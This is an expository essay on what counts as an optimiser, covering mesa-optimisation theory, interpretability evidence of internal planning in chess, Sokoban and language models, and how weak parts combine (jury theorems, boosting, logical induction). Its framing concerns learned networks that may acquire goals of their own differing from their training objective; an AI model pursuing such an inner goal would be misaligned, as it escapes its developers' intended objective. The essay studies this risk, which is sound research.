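In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimising system by its behaviour. Such a system tends to move from a broad range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce the error. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after that kind of interference.

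Yudkowsky measures optimisation by how unlikely the result is, while Flint's definition depends on whether the system would still reach the result after being disturbed. Flint's definition also doesn't require any part of the system to be the optimiser. If you cut a branch off a tree, the tree keeps growing towards its full size, but it has no separate part that optimises the rest. Natural selection explains why such trees exist, but it doesn't drive the growth of an individual tree. The tree's DNA doesn't control the growth either, since it can do nothing without the machinery of the cells.

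In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser by its mechanism. Under their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective that it represents explicitly. They wanted to know when training would produce a "mesa-optimiser", their term for a network with a goal of its own, which might differ from the goal of the training.

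The two definitions agree on some cases and not on others:

| System | Optimises by behaviour? | Optimises by mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | No |
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Ant colony | Yes | Doubtful |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes |

A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a nudge, but a barrier on the slope would stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together can recover from more kinds of disturbance. Flint sees a continuous scale between the two cases, with no point at which optimisation begins.

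The bottle cap example comes from the AI researcher Daniel Filan, who used it against definitions based only on how few outcomes a system allows. The cap fails Flint's test because water already outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. It fails the other test because it doesn't search for anything, though the person who designed it did.

In many ant species, foragers leave a scent on the ground and prefer to follow stronger scents. If one route to the food takes a minute and another takes two, ants on the short route make twice as many trips an hour, so its scent builds up faster and attracts more ants. If something blocks that route, the colony switches to the other one. In some experiments, though, a colony with an established trail ignored a shorter route that opened later. The colony tries several routes, and the strength of a trail works rather like a score, but no ant compares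 routes and nothing in the colony represents the goal of finding a short one. The colony therefore probably doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser.

A typical chess program passes both tests. It considers possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions and picks the best move. If you shift one of its pieces between turns, it will try to win from the new position.

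Chess also has a case that separates the definitions. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, programmers have computed the result of perfect play and stored it in tables. A program can play these endings perfectly by looking up its moves in the tables. It steers towards a win from any winnable position but hardly searches, because the programmers' computers did the searching when they made the tables.

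If optimisers are defined by their behaviour, many small parts can certainly form one without a controlling process, as the cells of a tree do. Defined by mechanism, every optimiser contains a search, so the question is whether a system can be powerful without being an optimiser in this sense. The endgame tables show that it can, if a design process has searched in advance. However, the seven-piece tables take up many terabytes, and nobody could store a table for the whole game.

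Flint also considers how easily a system can change targets, which often reveals a difference in mechanism. A small change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the valley instead. No comparably small change would make the ball roll to a different place, and a tree would need the same genetic change in all its cells. A system is easier to redirect if it stores its goal separately from its means of reaching it.

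### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski instead divides optimisation into selection and control. A selection process can try many options, see how each scores and keep the best, while a control process acts in the world and gets one attempt. The modules in the single-lamp lock perform selection, since a wrong setting only delays them. A missile that steers towards a moving target performs control, because it can't fly the route again.

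Whether a system works by selection or control affects how we measure its optimisation power. We can see how highly a selected option ranks because the alternatives exist or can be produced, but in control only one thing happens, so we have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

A control process doesn't have to consider any options. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, without comparing this with other options. But a controller that can predict the results of its actions could try out many actions internally and then carry out the best one. A chess program does this when it examines millions of lines on an internal board before making a move it can't take back. Dennett's "inner environment", in which an animal tests actions in its head, is the same idea.

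Prediction therefore makes it possible to use selection for control. A system that can predict its environment might still not search, or might search badly, but this link is why people often take evidence of prediction as evidence of search.

### When training should favour a search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that good performance always takes some minimum amount of optimisation, but that either the training or the trained network can supply it. Training can tune a large set of rules of thumb in advance, or it can produce a network that works out what to do in each new situation. They use a simple model to show when the second is better:

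optimisation per situation = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

P is the total optimisation that training can supply, in bits, and N is the number of different situations the network will face. The network's own search adds x bits in each situation, and f(x) is the number of bits training must use to produce a search that good. Training spreads the remaining P − f(x) bits across all N situations.

Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and a search that adds 20 bits in every situation uses 400 of them. With 10 situations, a network with only rules of thumb gets 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 bits for each, while a network with a search gets 600 ÷ 10 + 20 = 80. With 100 situations, the rules of thumb give 10 bits each and the network with a search gets 26. The two are equal at 20 situations.

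Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that many of its assumptions are questionable. The most important assumption is that every situation needs completely different behaviour. In practice, a rule such as "don't leave your queen where a pawn can take it" helps in millions of chess positions. The more widely such rules apply, the fewer situations need their own behaviour, and the weaker the case for a search.

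Training that favours simple networks may favour a search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than the list of turns through one very long maze. Training that favours fast networks may instead favour rules of thumb, because a search takes time to run.

### The world-model theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at a wide range of multi-step goals must have an internal model of its environment. The proof shows that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out, from its choices alone, how its environment behaves. Brooks, who built the layered robots, thought that a robot could do without an internal model because it can always consult the world itself, but the proof rules this out for such agents.

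The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. The agent has at least two actions, and the chance of each result depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. A goal is either a chain of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such chains. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

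Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The estimate of P recovered from the agent's choices is then off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent and a transition with probability 0.5, chains of 51 sub-goals are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.1, and chains of 5,001 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the chains must be about twice as long for the same accuracy.

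A simplified version of the method shows why this works. Suppose a lever works 70% of the time. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times and let it choose between two goals, getting the lever to work at most 40 times or more than 40 times. The agent must choose with its first action, and a competent agent will choose "more than 40". We then repeat the question with 50, 60 and so on. The agent switches to "at most" at around 70, and from this we can infer how reliable the lever is. The agent needn't state a probability or even represent one in a form we would recognise.

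The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about these probabilities. The theorem is therefore compatible with Brooks's robots, since avoiding obstacles mostly requires the right response at the right moment. A competent agent with long-range goals may also know little about very rare events.

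Real agents won't be competent at every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that break this assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer chains. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to environments the agent can't fully observe.

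An older theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby is often summarised as proving that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues think it proves only that the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, which could include doing the same thing in every state.

Their theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains a model, but they are careful not to claim that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem. We could recover the lever's reliability from the table's entries, although nothing in it predicts the result of a pull or compares two plans. Such a table would quickly become impractical, since even 20 states give 3.2 million chains of five target states. A small agent that performs as well must therefore compute its choices somehow. It could be searching,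 but the theorem doesn't show whether it is.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that people use the term "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be seen as containing one. The term therefore doesn't show whether a network searches, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

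### Early evidence from chess and arithmetic

Two studies from 2024 found quite different results. Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the search procedure that the full program adds to it. On its own, the network proposes a move after processing the position once. Hubinger and colleagues had guessed in 2019 that a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well by itself.

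Jenner and colleagues altered the network's activity at individual squares of the board. In some positions, the choice of the next move depended heavily on activity at the square where a piece would land two moves later. They also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple classifier predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

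The chess study is good evidence of look-ahead, but looking along one promising line is a more limited ability than comparing many. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) notes that the study didn't investigate a wider ability to plan.

The other study, by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, examined how language models do simple arithmetic. They found many neurons that each follow a rule of thumb, rather than a general procedure for addition or a memorised list of answers. Given 47 + 35, for example, one neuron might raise the probability of answers between 80 and 90 while another raises the probability of answers ending in 2. Only 82 gets support from both. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that a combination of such rules, in no particular order, explains most of the models' accuracy.

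### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. DeepMind researchers designed a network that learned to play Sokoban well by trial and error. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. The network keeps a grid of numbers laid out like the board and updates these numbers several times before each move.

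Bush and colleagues trained one of these networks and looked for plans inside it using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. Their probes used the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square to predict, fairly well, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Probes given only the board did much worse, so the network must have computed much of the answer itself.

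Together, the predictions for all the squares look like a plan, with routes that connect boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched the network extend routes forward from the boxes and back from the targets, and abandon a route that turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plan became more accurate. The agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when these plans appeared.

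To test whether the agent follows its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They then added patterns to the network's activity that represented "never go here" on the short route and the first step of the long one. The agent took the long route for its own path in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, and chose the long route for a box in 56–81%. With random patterns of similar strength, the figures were 28–34% for the agent's path and 4–32% for the box's.

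*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how another network of this design makes its plans. The network has 96 "channels", each storing one number for every square. The paper reports that 59 of these hold the plan. For example, a high number in one channel might mean "a box on this square will move right".

The network starts by marking short stretches of path next to the boxes and targets. Small sets of connections then extend each stretch by a square or so at a time, usually turning only when the path can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

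Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also altered the channels for box movement, which made the agent take a different action of their choosing in 86.3% of cases. When they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

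They also used their account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Its plans faded over longer distances, but strengthening the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. They found the same main parts in four other networks they trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimiser. The network clearly generates possible routes, rejects some and chooses among the rest. Whether it represents its objective explicitly is less clear. The numbers that represent a path also serve as its score, and they don't record the path's length. The network usually prefers shorter routes, but only because they connect a box to a target sooner. A strict reader of Hubinger and colleagues' definition could call this a search without a fully explicit goal.

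The network's design probably helped. It applies the same local connections at every square, which suits a grid game where each push affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a different type of network and from a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Planning in language models

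A language model writes one token at a time, but it might still plan the rest of its sentence. Rhyme is a convenient test, because the model either chooses a rhyming word early and writes towards it, or waits until the end of the line to find a word that fits.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead. In one poem, the first line was about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model wrote the second line, its internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

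Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. To count as part of a plan, a feature must promote a word that the model hasn't written yet. Suppressing the feature early must also stop that word from appearing, and must change the next word and at least one word in between.

They gave the carrot poem to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of its features passed the test. Much like the arithmetic neurons, some features responded to the sound of the rhyme and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", and the two groups seem to have combined only when the model reached the last word.

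The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma after the list's name because it was already preparing the "1" that refers to the second element. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", it closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. Across 60 tasks that the model could solve, it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

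These results depend on the method's assumptions about what a plan looks like inside a model, so a different test might find plans in answers that this one classed as improvised. Nainani and colleagues also left some cases undecided, for example when the later word was already in the prompt.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested rhyming in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Using probes, they found information about the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family at the line break, before the second line begins. But in their tests, only one model used this information.

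For this test, they took the model's activity at the line break from a poem whose first line ends in "fear" and inserted it into one whose first line ends in "fright". If the model relies on a plan stored at the line break, its second line should now rhyme with "fear". Across five such pairs of poems, this worked up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B (95% confidence interval 48–78%). It had almost no effect in nearly all the other models, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Those models get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they produce the rhyming word.

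In Gemma-3-27B, five of the components that carry information between tokens account for most of the effect. When Ma and Rui altered only what these five pass from the rhyme word to the line break, the rhyme changed in 57% of cases. Altering randomly chosen components had no effect. Smaller Gemma-3 models didn't store a usable plan at the line break, but neither did the larger Llama model, so size can't be the whole explanation.

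Ma and Rui's result is a reason for caution about probes, which can find information about a network's future output even if the network doesn't use it. Similarly, an agent can contain a world model without planning. The chess and Sokoban studies are stronger evidence because the researchers also changed the networks' activity and saw the moves change.

Choosing a rhyme in advance still isn't much of a search, because a search has to consider alternatives. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked directly for alternatives in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They compressed a model's activity into simple codes and measured how much the codes for different parts of the computation revealed about one another. Before the first word of the answer, the activity contained information about later words in tasks such as finding a path, but mostly about the next word in tasks where only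 neighbouring words matter. The models also kept information about correct answers they didn't give.

Keeping alternatives available is part of searching, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured averages over many texts without intervening, and they don't treat their measure as a direct measure of planning. No study here shows a language model generating several complete plans internally, scoring them and choosing the best. Models that reason in writing can do some of this in their text, but we can't infer from that what happens inside the network between one word and the next.

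### Rules of thumb that add up to a search

The evidence suggests that a network can use both rules of thumb and search. Gemma-2-2B uses both within a single program. The strongest chess and Go programs have combined them by design for years, using learned rules of thumb to guide which moves the search examines.

In the Sokoban network, the search consists of rules of thumb. Each set of path-extending connections covers only a three-by-three patch of squares and follows a rule such as "if the path goes right here, continue it to the right". None has information about the whole puzzle, but together they explore routes from both ends, drop blocked ones and select one that works. This is a small, well-tested example of modules forming a search without a run-time controller. Competition at each square determines which route is selected, much like the mutual suppression that could replace a central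 step in the global workspace.

Rules of thumb don't always combine into a search, though. The arithmetic neurons combine their outputs without testing possible answers, which is enough for sums like those in their training data. A search is most useful when a problem is new and its parts constrain one another, as the boxes in Sokoban do. Hubinger and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect this, but the evidence so far comes from a few networks and a narrow range of tasks.

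The Sokoban network also had a thorough design process. Bush and colleagues trained their version on 250 million moves, and after each batch the training procedure calculated how every connection should change. The finished network runs without a controller, but during training an outside procedure assigned credit to all of its parts.

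## When many weak parts outperform the best of them

The rules inside the Sokoban network together perform a search that none of them could carry out alone. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several results about when weak parts combine into something strong. The conditions of each result show what the parts must contribute and what must come from elsewhere.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

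In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet asked how far we can trust a majority vote. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, the number of voters is odd so that there are no ties, and all voters have the same chance, above one half, of being right. Suppose also that their errors are independent. Condorcet showed that a larger group is then more likely to reach the right answer, and that its chance of doing so approaches certainty as the group grows.

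If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and among 101 voters about 98%. On average, about 61 of the 101 vote correctly, and that number typically varies by about five, so it rarely falls to 50 or below. A majority vote among about 40 such voters is as reliable as one expert who is right 90% of the time. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 of them to reach 98%. The effect reverses when voters are right less than half the time, so if each of 101 voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 2% of the time.

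The gain is greater when a task needs many decisions. A task might consist of twenty yes-or-no questions, like the settings of the twenty-switch lock. If errors on different questions are also independent, a single voter who is right 60% of the time would get all twenty right about once in 27,000 attempts, while majorities of 101 such voters would do so in about two attempts out of three.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, and a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes for the same reasons. They may have heard the same lying witness, learned the same method, or sat in the same hot courtroom.

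Suppose the evidence points the right way in three-quarters of cases and misleads in the rest. If each voter is right 70% of the time in the first group and 30% of the time in the second, each is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Voters | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if the evidence misleads everyone in a quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
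| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 75% |

Adding voters cancels out their individual errors but not the errors they share. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. In their version, a very large group is right when the evidence points the right way, and half the time when it points neither way. If everyone copies one leader who is right 60% of the time, a thousand voters are also right 60% of the time.

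The same design process shaped all the modules of a mind, so it is an obvious cause of shared errors. Modules that learned from the same data will also tend to fail where that data has gaps, which limits how well voting works when copies of one AI model vote on each step of a task.

Voters with unequal ability cause a different problem. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the best voter would do better alone. Giving that voter three votes fixes this, but it requires identifying the best voter, which is a form of credit assignment.

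### How boosting makes errors differ

In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method that finds rules only slightly better than guessing can always be turned into one that is highly accurate. It can, using a technique called boosting. Unlike a jury, boosting doesn't depend on the parts happening to make different mistakes.

Suppose we have ten e-mails, each marked as spam or not, and a procedure that finds only crude rules, such as "it's spam if it mentions a prize". Each e-mail starts with a weight of 0.1. The first rule gets six right and four wrong. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, then raises the weight of each misclassified e-mail to 0.125 and lowers the weight of each of the others to about 0.083, so each group has half the total weight.

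Under the new weights, the first rule is right exactly half the time, which is no better than chance. The procedure has to find a rule that beats chance, so it can't return the same one. The new rule has to do better on the e-mails the first rule got wrong. The algorithm then adjusts the weights again, and the process repeats.

At the end, all the rules vote, and more accurate rules have more influence. A rule with weighted error ε gets a vote of ½ ln((1 − ε) ÷ ε), which is about 0.20 for an error of 40% and 0.42 for an error of 30%.

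If every rule beats chance by at least γ (gamma) on the weights it faced, then after T rounds the combined vote is wrong on at most this fraction of the examples:

training error ≤ exp(−2 × γ² × T)

With γ = 0.1, meaning that each rule is right 60% of the time, the bound falls below 1% at T = 231 and below one in a thousand at T = 346. If there are 1,000 examples, the combined rule must then get all of them right, because even one mistake would be an error rate of one in a thousand.

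The same expression bounds the error of a majority vote by T independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. Boosting therefore gets the jury theorem's guarantee without needing independent rules.

Boosting needs a rule that beats chance however the examples are weighted. If two identical e-mails have opposite labels, no rule can get both right, and the weights can build up on the pair until no rule beats chance. Wrong labels cause a similar problem, because the algorithm keeps directing new rules towards examples that earlier rules classified correctly but that were mislabelled. The bound also covers only the training examples. Boosted rules often do well on new cases, but explaining why takes a separate argument.

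The step that updates the weights is a small central process. It checks each rule against every example, determines what the next rule should focus on, and sets how much each rule's vote counts. The step therefore assigns credit and, to some extent, directs the work. It requires only a few lines of arithmetic and no knowledge of spam. After training, the rules can run without it.

Finding all the rules at once, with nothing passed from one round to the next, would take far more computation. Karbasi and Larsen (2023), in *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, proved that replacing most of the rounds with parallel work makes the total computation grow exponentially. *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* (2024) extended this result to much smaller reductions in the number of rounds. Unless a boosting algorithm's number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/γ², its computation grows exponentially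 with the complexity of the available rules. Halving the edge γ therefore quadruples the number of rounds needed.

These theorems show that the rules have to take turns, but they don't show that the rules need a controller. Each rule could pass the updated weights directly to the next, much as rules in the bucket brigade pass payments along a chain. The rules can't easily do without information about what the others got wrong.

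### A market in mathematical statements

Boosting learns from examples with known answers, but in many cases the answers come slowly or not at all. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market designed for one such case, in which a reasoner must assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet had time to prove or refute. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

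In their market, each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement, so a price of 50 cents means 50%. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a theorem prover slowly settles some of the statements. A trader is any strategy whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

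A set of prices passes Garrabrant and colleagues' test if no such trader can exploit it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, defines exploiting the market as holding assets whose possible value grows without limit while possible losses stay limited. Prices can therefore pass the test even if a trader makes money for a long time, as long as its total gains are limited.

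If the market kept pricing claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger n, a simple trader could sell every one of them and make money on about nine out of ten. Its profits would grow without limit, so prices that pass the test can't stay there. They settle at about 10 cents, unless some efficient trader can predict the digits better than that.

Many other guarantees follow from the same test. The prices become logically consistent in the limit, so a statement never ends up more probable than something it implies. If a program always produces outputs in a certain range, the prices come to reflect this in good time, often long before anyone could run the program far enough to check. The market also comes to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own prices.

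The algorithm that achieves this keeps a growing list of traders, which eventually includes every efficient trader, and limits how much each can lose. Each day, a price-setting step searches for prices at which the traders' combined orders can make almost no money, whatever the truth turns out to be.

In a simplified case with one statement, the first trader gives the statement an 80% chance of being true and buys (0.8 − price) shares. The second gives it a 50% chance and has twice as much money, so it buys 2 × (0.5 − price) shares, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.6, the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so the orders cancel. This price is the average of the two probabilities, weighted by each trader's money. If the statement proves true, the first trader gains 8 cents from the second, which gives it slightly more influence on later prices.

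With many statements and traders, each order can depend on all of the prices. A theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, but the published algorithm finds them by trying possible sets of prices one after another. Twenty statements with a hundred possible prices each have 10⁴⁰ combinations. The algorithm also has to run all the traders on its list, which gets longer every day, and an excellent trader might not join for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that the algorithm doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next.

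Most of the traders in this market are useless, and a jury with members like these would do badly. The market's guarantee requires only that a good trader eventually joins. Nobody has to know which one it is, because it gets richer at the others' expense. Setting the prices, however, takes far more computation than counting votes. The price-setting step adds no mathematical judgements of its own, but it has to find prices that satisfy all the traders at once. This is a large central computation, and the market could not work without it.

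### Whether diversity beats ability

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a simulation and a theorem that they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". Page later wrote that this claim was as certain as 1 + 1 = 2, and organisations including NASA have cited his work on diversity.

The simulation uses a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value, and the task is to find the highest value. A problem solver is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. It looks 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with 4 and 13, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. A group works in turns, each member starting from where the last one got stuck, and stops when nobody can improve on the result. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible problem solvers. Hong and Page found that a group of ten chosen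 at random did better than a group of the ten best individuals.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* and got the same result. Her lists of problem solvers suggest why. Three of her ten best used the same steps, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders. The ten best together used only ten of the twenty step sizes, while her example of a random group used nineteen. A group gets stuck only where none of its step sizes leads higher, so the random group gets stuck less often.

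Thompson thought the theorem was close to worthless. She found a counterexample to the published version, though assuming that no two points have the same value fixes the theorem. The corrected theorem assumes that the best problem solver sometimes fails and that all the different problem solvers together always succeed. It also allows unlimited copies of each. With six kinds of problem solver, fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly all be copies of the best one. These copies do no better together than one does alone, so the random group wins. This result is correct but unsurprising, and it doesn't help an employer decide whom to hire.

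She also argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, a familiar idea in computer science, rather than those of diversity. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing lists position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity by this measure, they did worse than a typical random group.

This objection is stronger against the measure than against the idea. The measure counts "10, 6, 17" and "17, 10, 6" as completely different, although both contain the same three step sizes. Ten lists could get the highest possible score while using only ten step sizes between them. Differences between members matter only when they let one member move from a point where another is stuck.

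Other writers disagree about how much of the claim still holds. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem and calls most of Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but calls her discussion of randomness valuable. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supports Thompson's criticism. It changes the assumptions to ones it presents as a fairer comparison and proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity".

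Both theorems can be true because they have different assumptions, so which one applies depends on the task. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* notes that random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when the problem has many misleading peaks and there are many possible ways to search. When there are no misleading peaks, one good searcher is enough. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimating a quantity, but less for hard technical problems.

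The simulation also makes the task much easier for its groups. Every member can read the value of any point it looks at without error, and all agree that higher is better. No controller directs their search, but the setup already gives them a common way to compare results. The task is also small enough for a single program to check all 2,000 points, and Thompson points out that such a program would beat any group.

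### When less capable parts do better

The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues claim that making an individual part better can be harmful in itself, which it has not been in the cases so far. *Getting closer to the goal by being less capable* (Manrique, Klein et al., 2019) models a fruit fly larva, whose body segments act partly independently, as 101 agents that jointly steer towards a target.

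At each step, every agent tries to turn the body slightly left or right, and the body turns according to the difference between the two sides. All the agents then receive the same signal: 1 if the body is now better aligned with the target, 0 if it isn't. Each agent remembers the last m signals and has two strategies, which are tables that give a direction for every possible sequence of m signals. It uses whichever strategy would have done better so far. Manrique and colleagues filled in the tables at random.

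The body got closest to its target when the agents remembered five signals. With a memory of one signal, there are only four possible tables, which means many agents share a table and push in the same direction. The body turns too far one way and then too far the other, like a canoe whose paddlers all switch sides together. With a long memory, there are so many possible tables that hardly any two agents act alike, and the body wanders almost at random. At five signals, groups that push in opposite directions largely cancel out, leaving moderate turns. The best memory length stayed the same when the researchers corrupted some of the signals.

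In the model, the large crowds form among the agents with the shortest memories. The press release, *Decentralized systems are more efficient at reaching a target* (2019), partly reverses this, saying that crowds form as the parts get cleverer.

The study also defines "capable" narrowly, as having a longer memory. A longer memory gives an agent bigger tables, but their entries are still random, and the agent can only choose between its two tables, not rewrite them. The study therefore shows that more memory doesn't help agents that can't learn to use it, which is less surprising than the title suggests. It provides little evidence about whether a controller would have done better. The mathematician David Wolpert praised the work in Scientific American's *Artificial “Dumbness” May Be a Solution for Engineering Smart Machines*, but pointed out that it doesn't compare the model with any other.

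*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes a related experiment with seven agents, each running a small language model. In every round, each agent either tries to use a shared resource, such as a charging point, or holds back. If more agents try than the resource can serve, it overloads. The agents see how many tried in recent rounds, predict how many will try next, and adjust how much they trust the prediction.

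A varied group of seven learning agents almost never overloaded a resource that could serve five or six of them. When the resource could serve only one, a group that also formed factions overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, compared with about 26% if each agent had tried to use it at random with a probability of one in seven. The crossover came when the resource could serve roughly half of the group. Johnson attributes this to the size of the factions, typically two factions of three agents and one agent on its own. Three agents acting together overload a resource with room for two, but not one with room for four.

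The comparison favours the simple agents because their designer used the capacity and the number of agents to set their probability of trying, while the learning agents were given neither figure. But a little coordination would have been enough, since an agreed rota would have prevented every overload without requiring clever agents.

### Conditions that recur

Combining weak parts works when the parts have some competence, their errors differ, and a suitable rule combines what they produce. Strength in one of these conditions can partly make up for weakness in another. A plain majority vote needs voters who beat chance on average, but a market can work with any number of bad traders if it moves money from them to good ones. Some methods also create the differences in errors that a jury can only get from its choice of members. Boosting does this by focusing each new rule on the cases that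 earlier rules got wrong.

The more work the combining rule does, the less the parts have to contribute. Counting votes is trivial, reweighting examples takes some central bookkeeping, and setting the prices in a logical inductor takes an impractical amount of computation. None of these rules contains the answer or resembles an executive that understands the problem. But a collection without a suitable rule can do worse than its members, as the overloaded charging point shows.

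In all the successful cases, the same standard also applies to every part, whether that is the right verdict, the correct label, the truth of a theorem or the height of a point. The agents at the charging point had no shared standard. When only one of the seven could be served, agents in the factions that mostly followed their predictions still won 84% of the time, while the group as a whole was failing.

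## Whether a collection of sub-agents pursues one goal

An optimiser has to steer towards something, so a collection of sub-agents like those at the charging point has optimisation power only if the collection as a whole has an ordering of outcomes. It may not have one, even when every sub-agent has a clear ordering of its own.

### Going round in circles

Suppose three sub-agents vote on options A, B and C, with these preferences:

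| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | A | B | C |
| Sub-agent 2 | B | C | A |
| Sub-agent 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three sub-agents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle like this.

If the group has A, a majority will vote to pay a penny to swap it for C, another penny to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The group then has A again but three fewer pennies, and it will pay for the first swap again. No sub-agent has made a mistake, because each voted for the two swaps that gave it an option one place higher in its ranking and against the swap that gave it an option two places lower.

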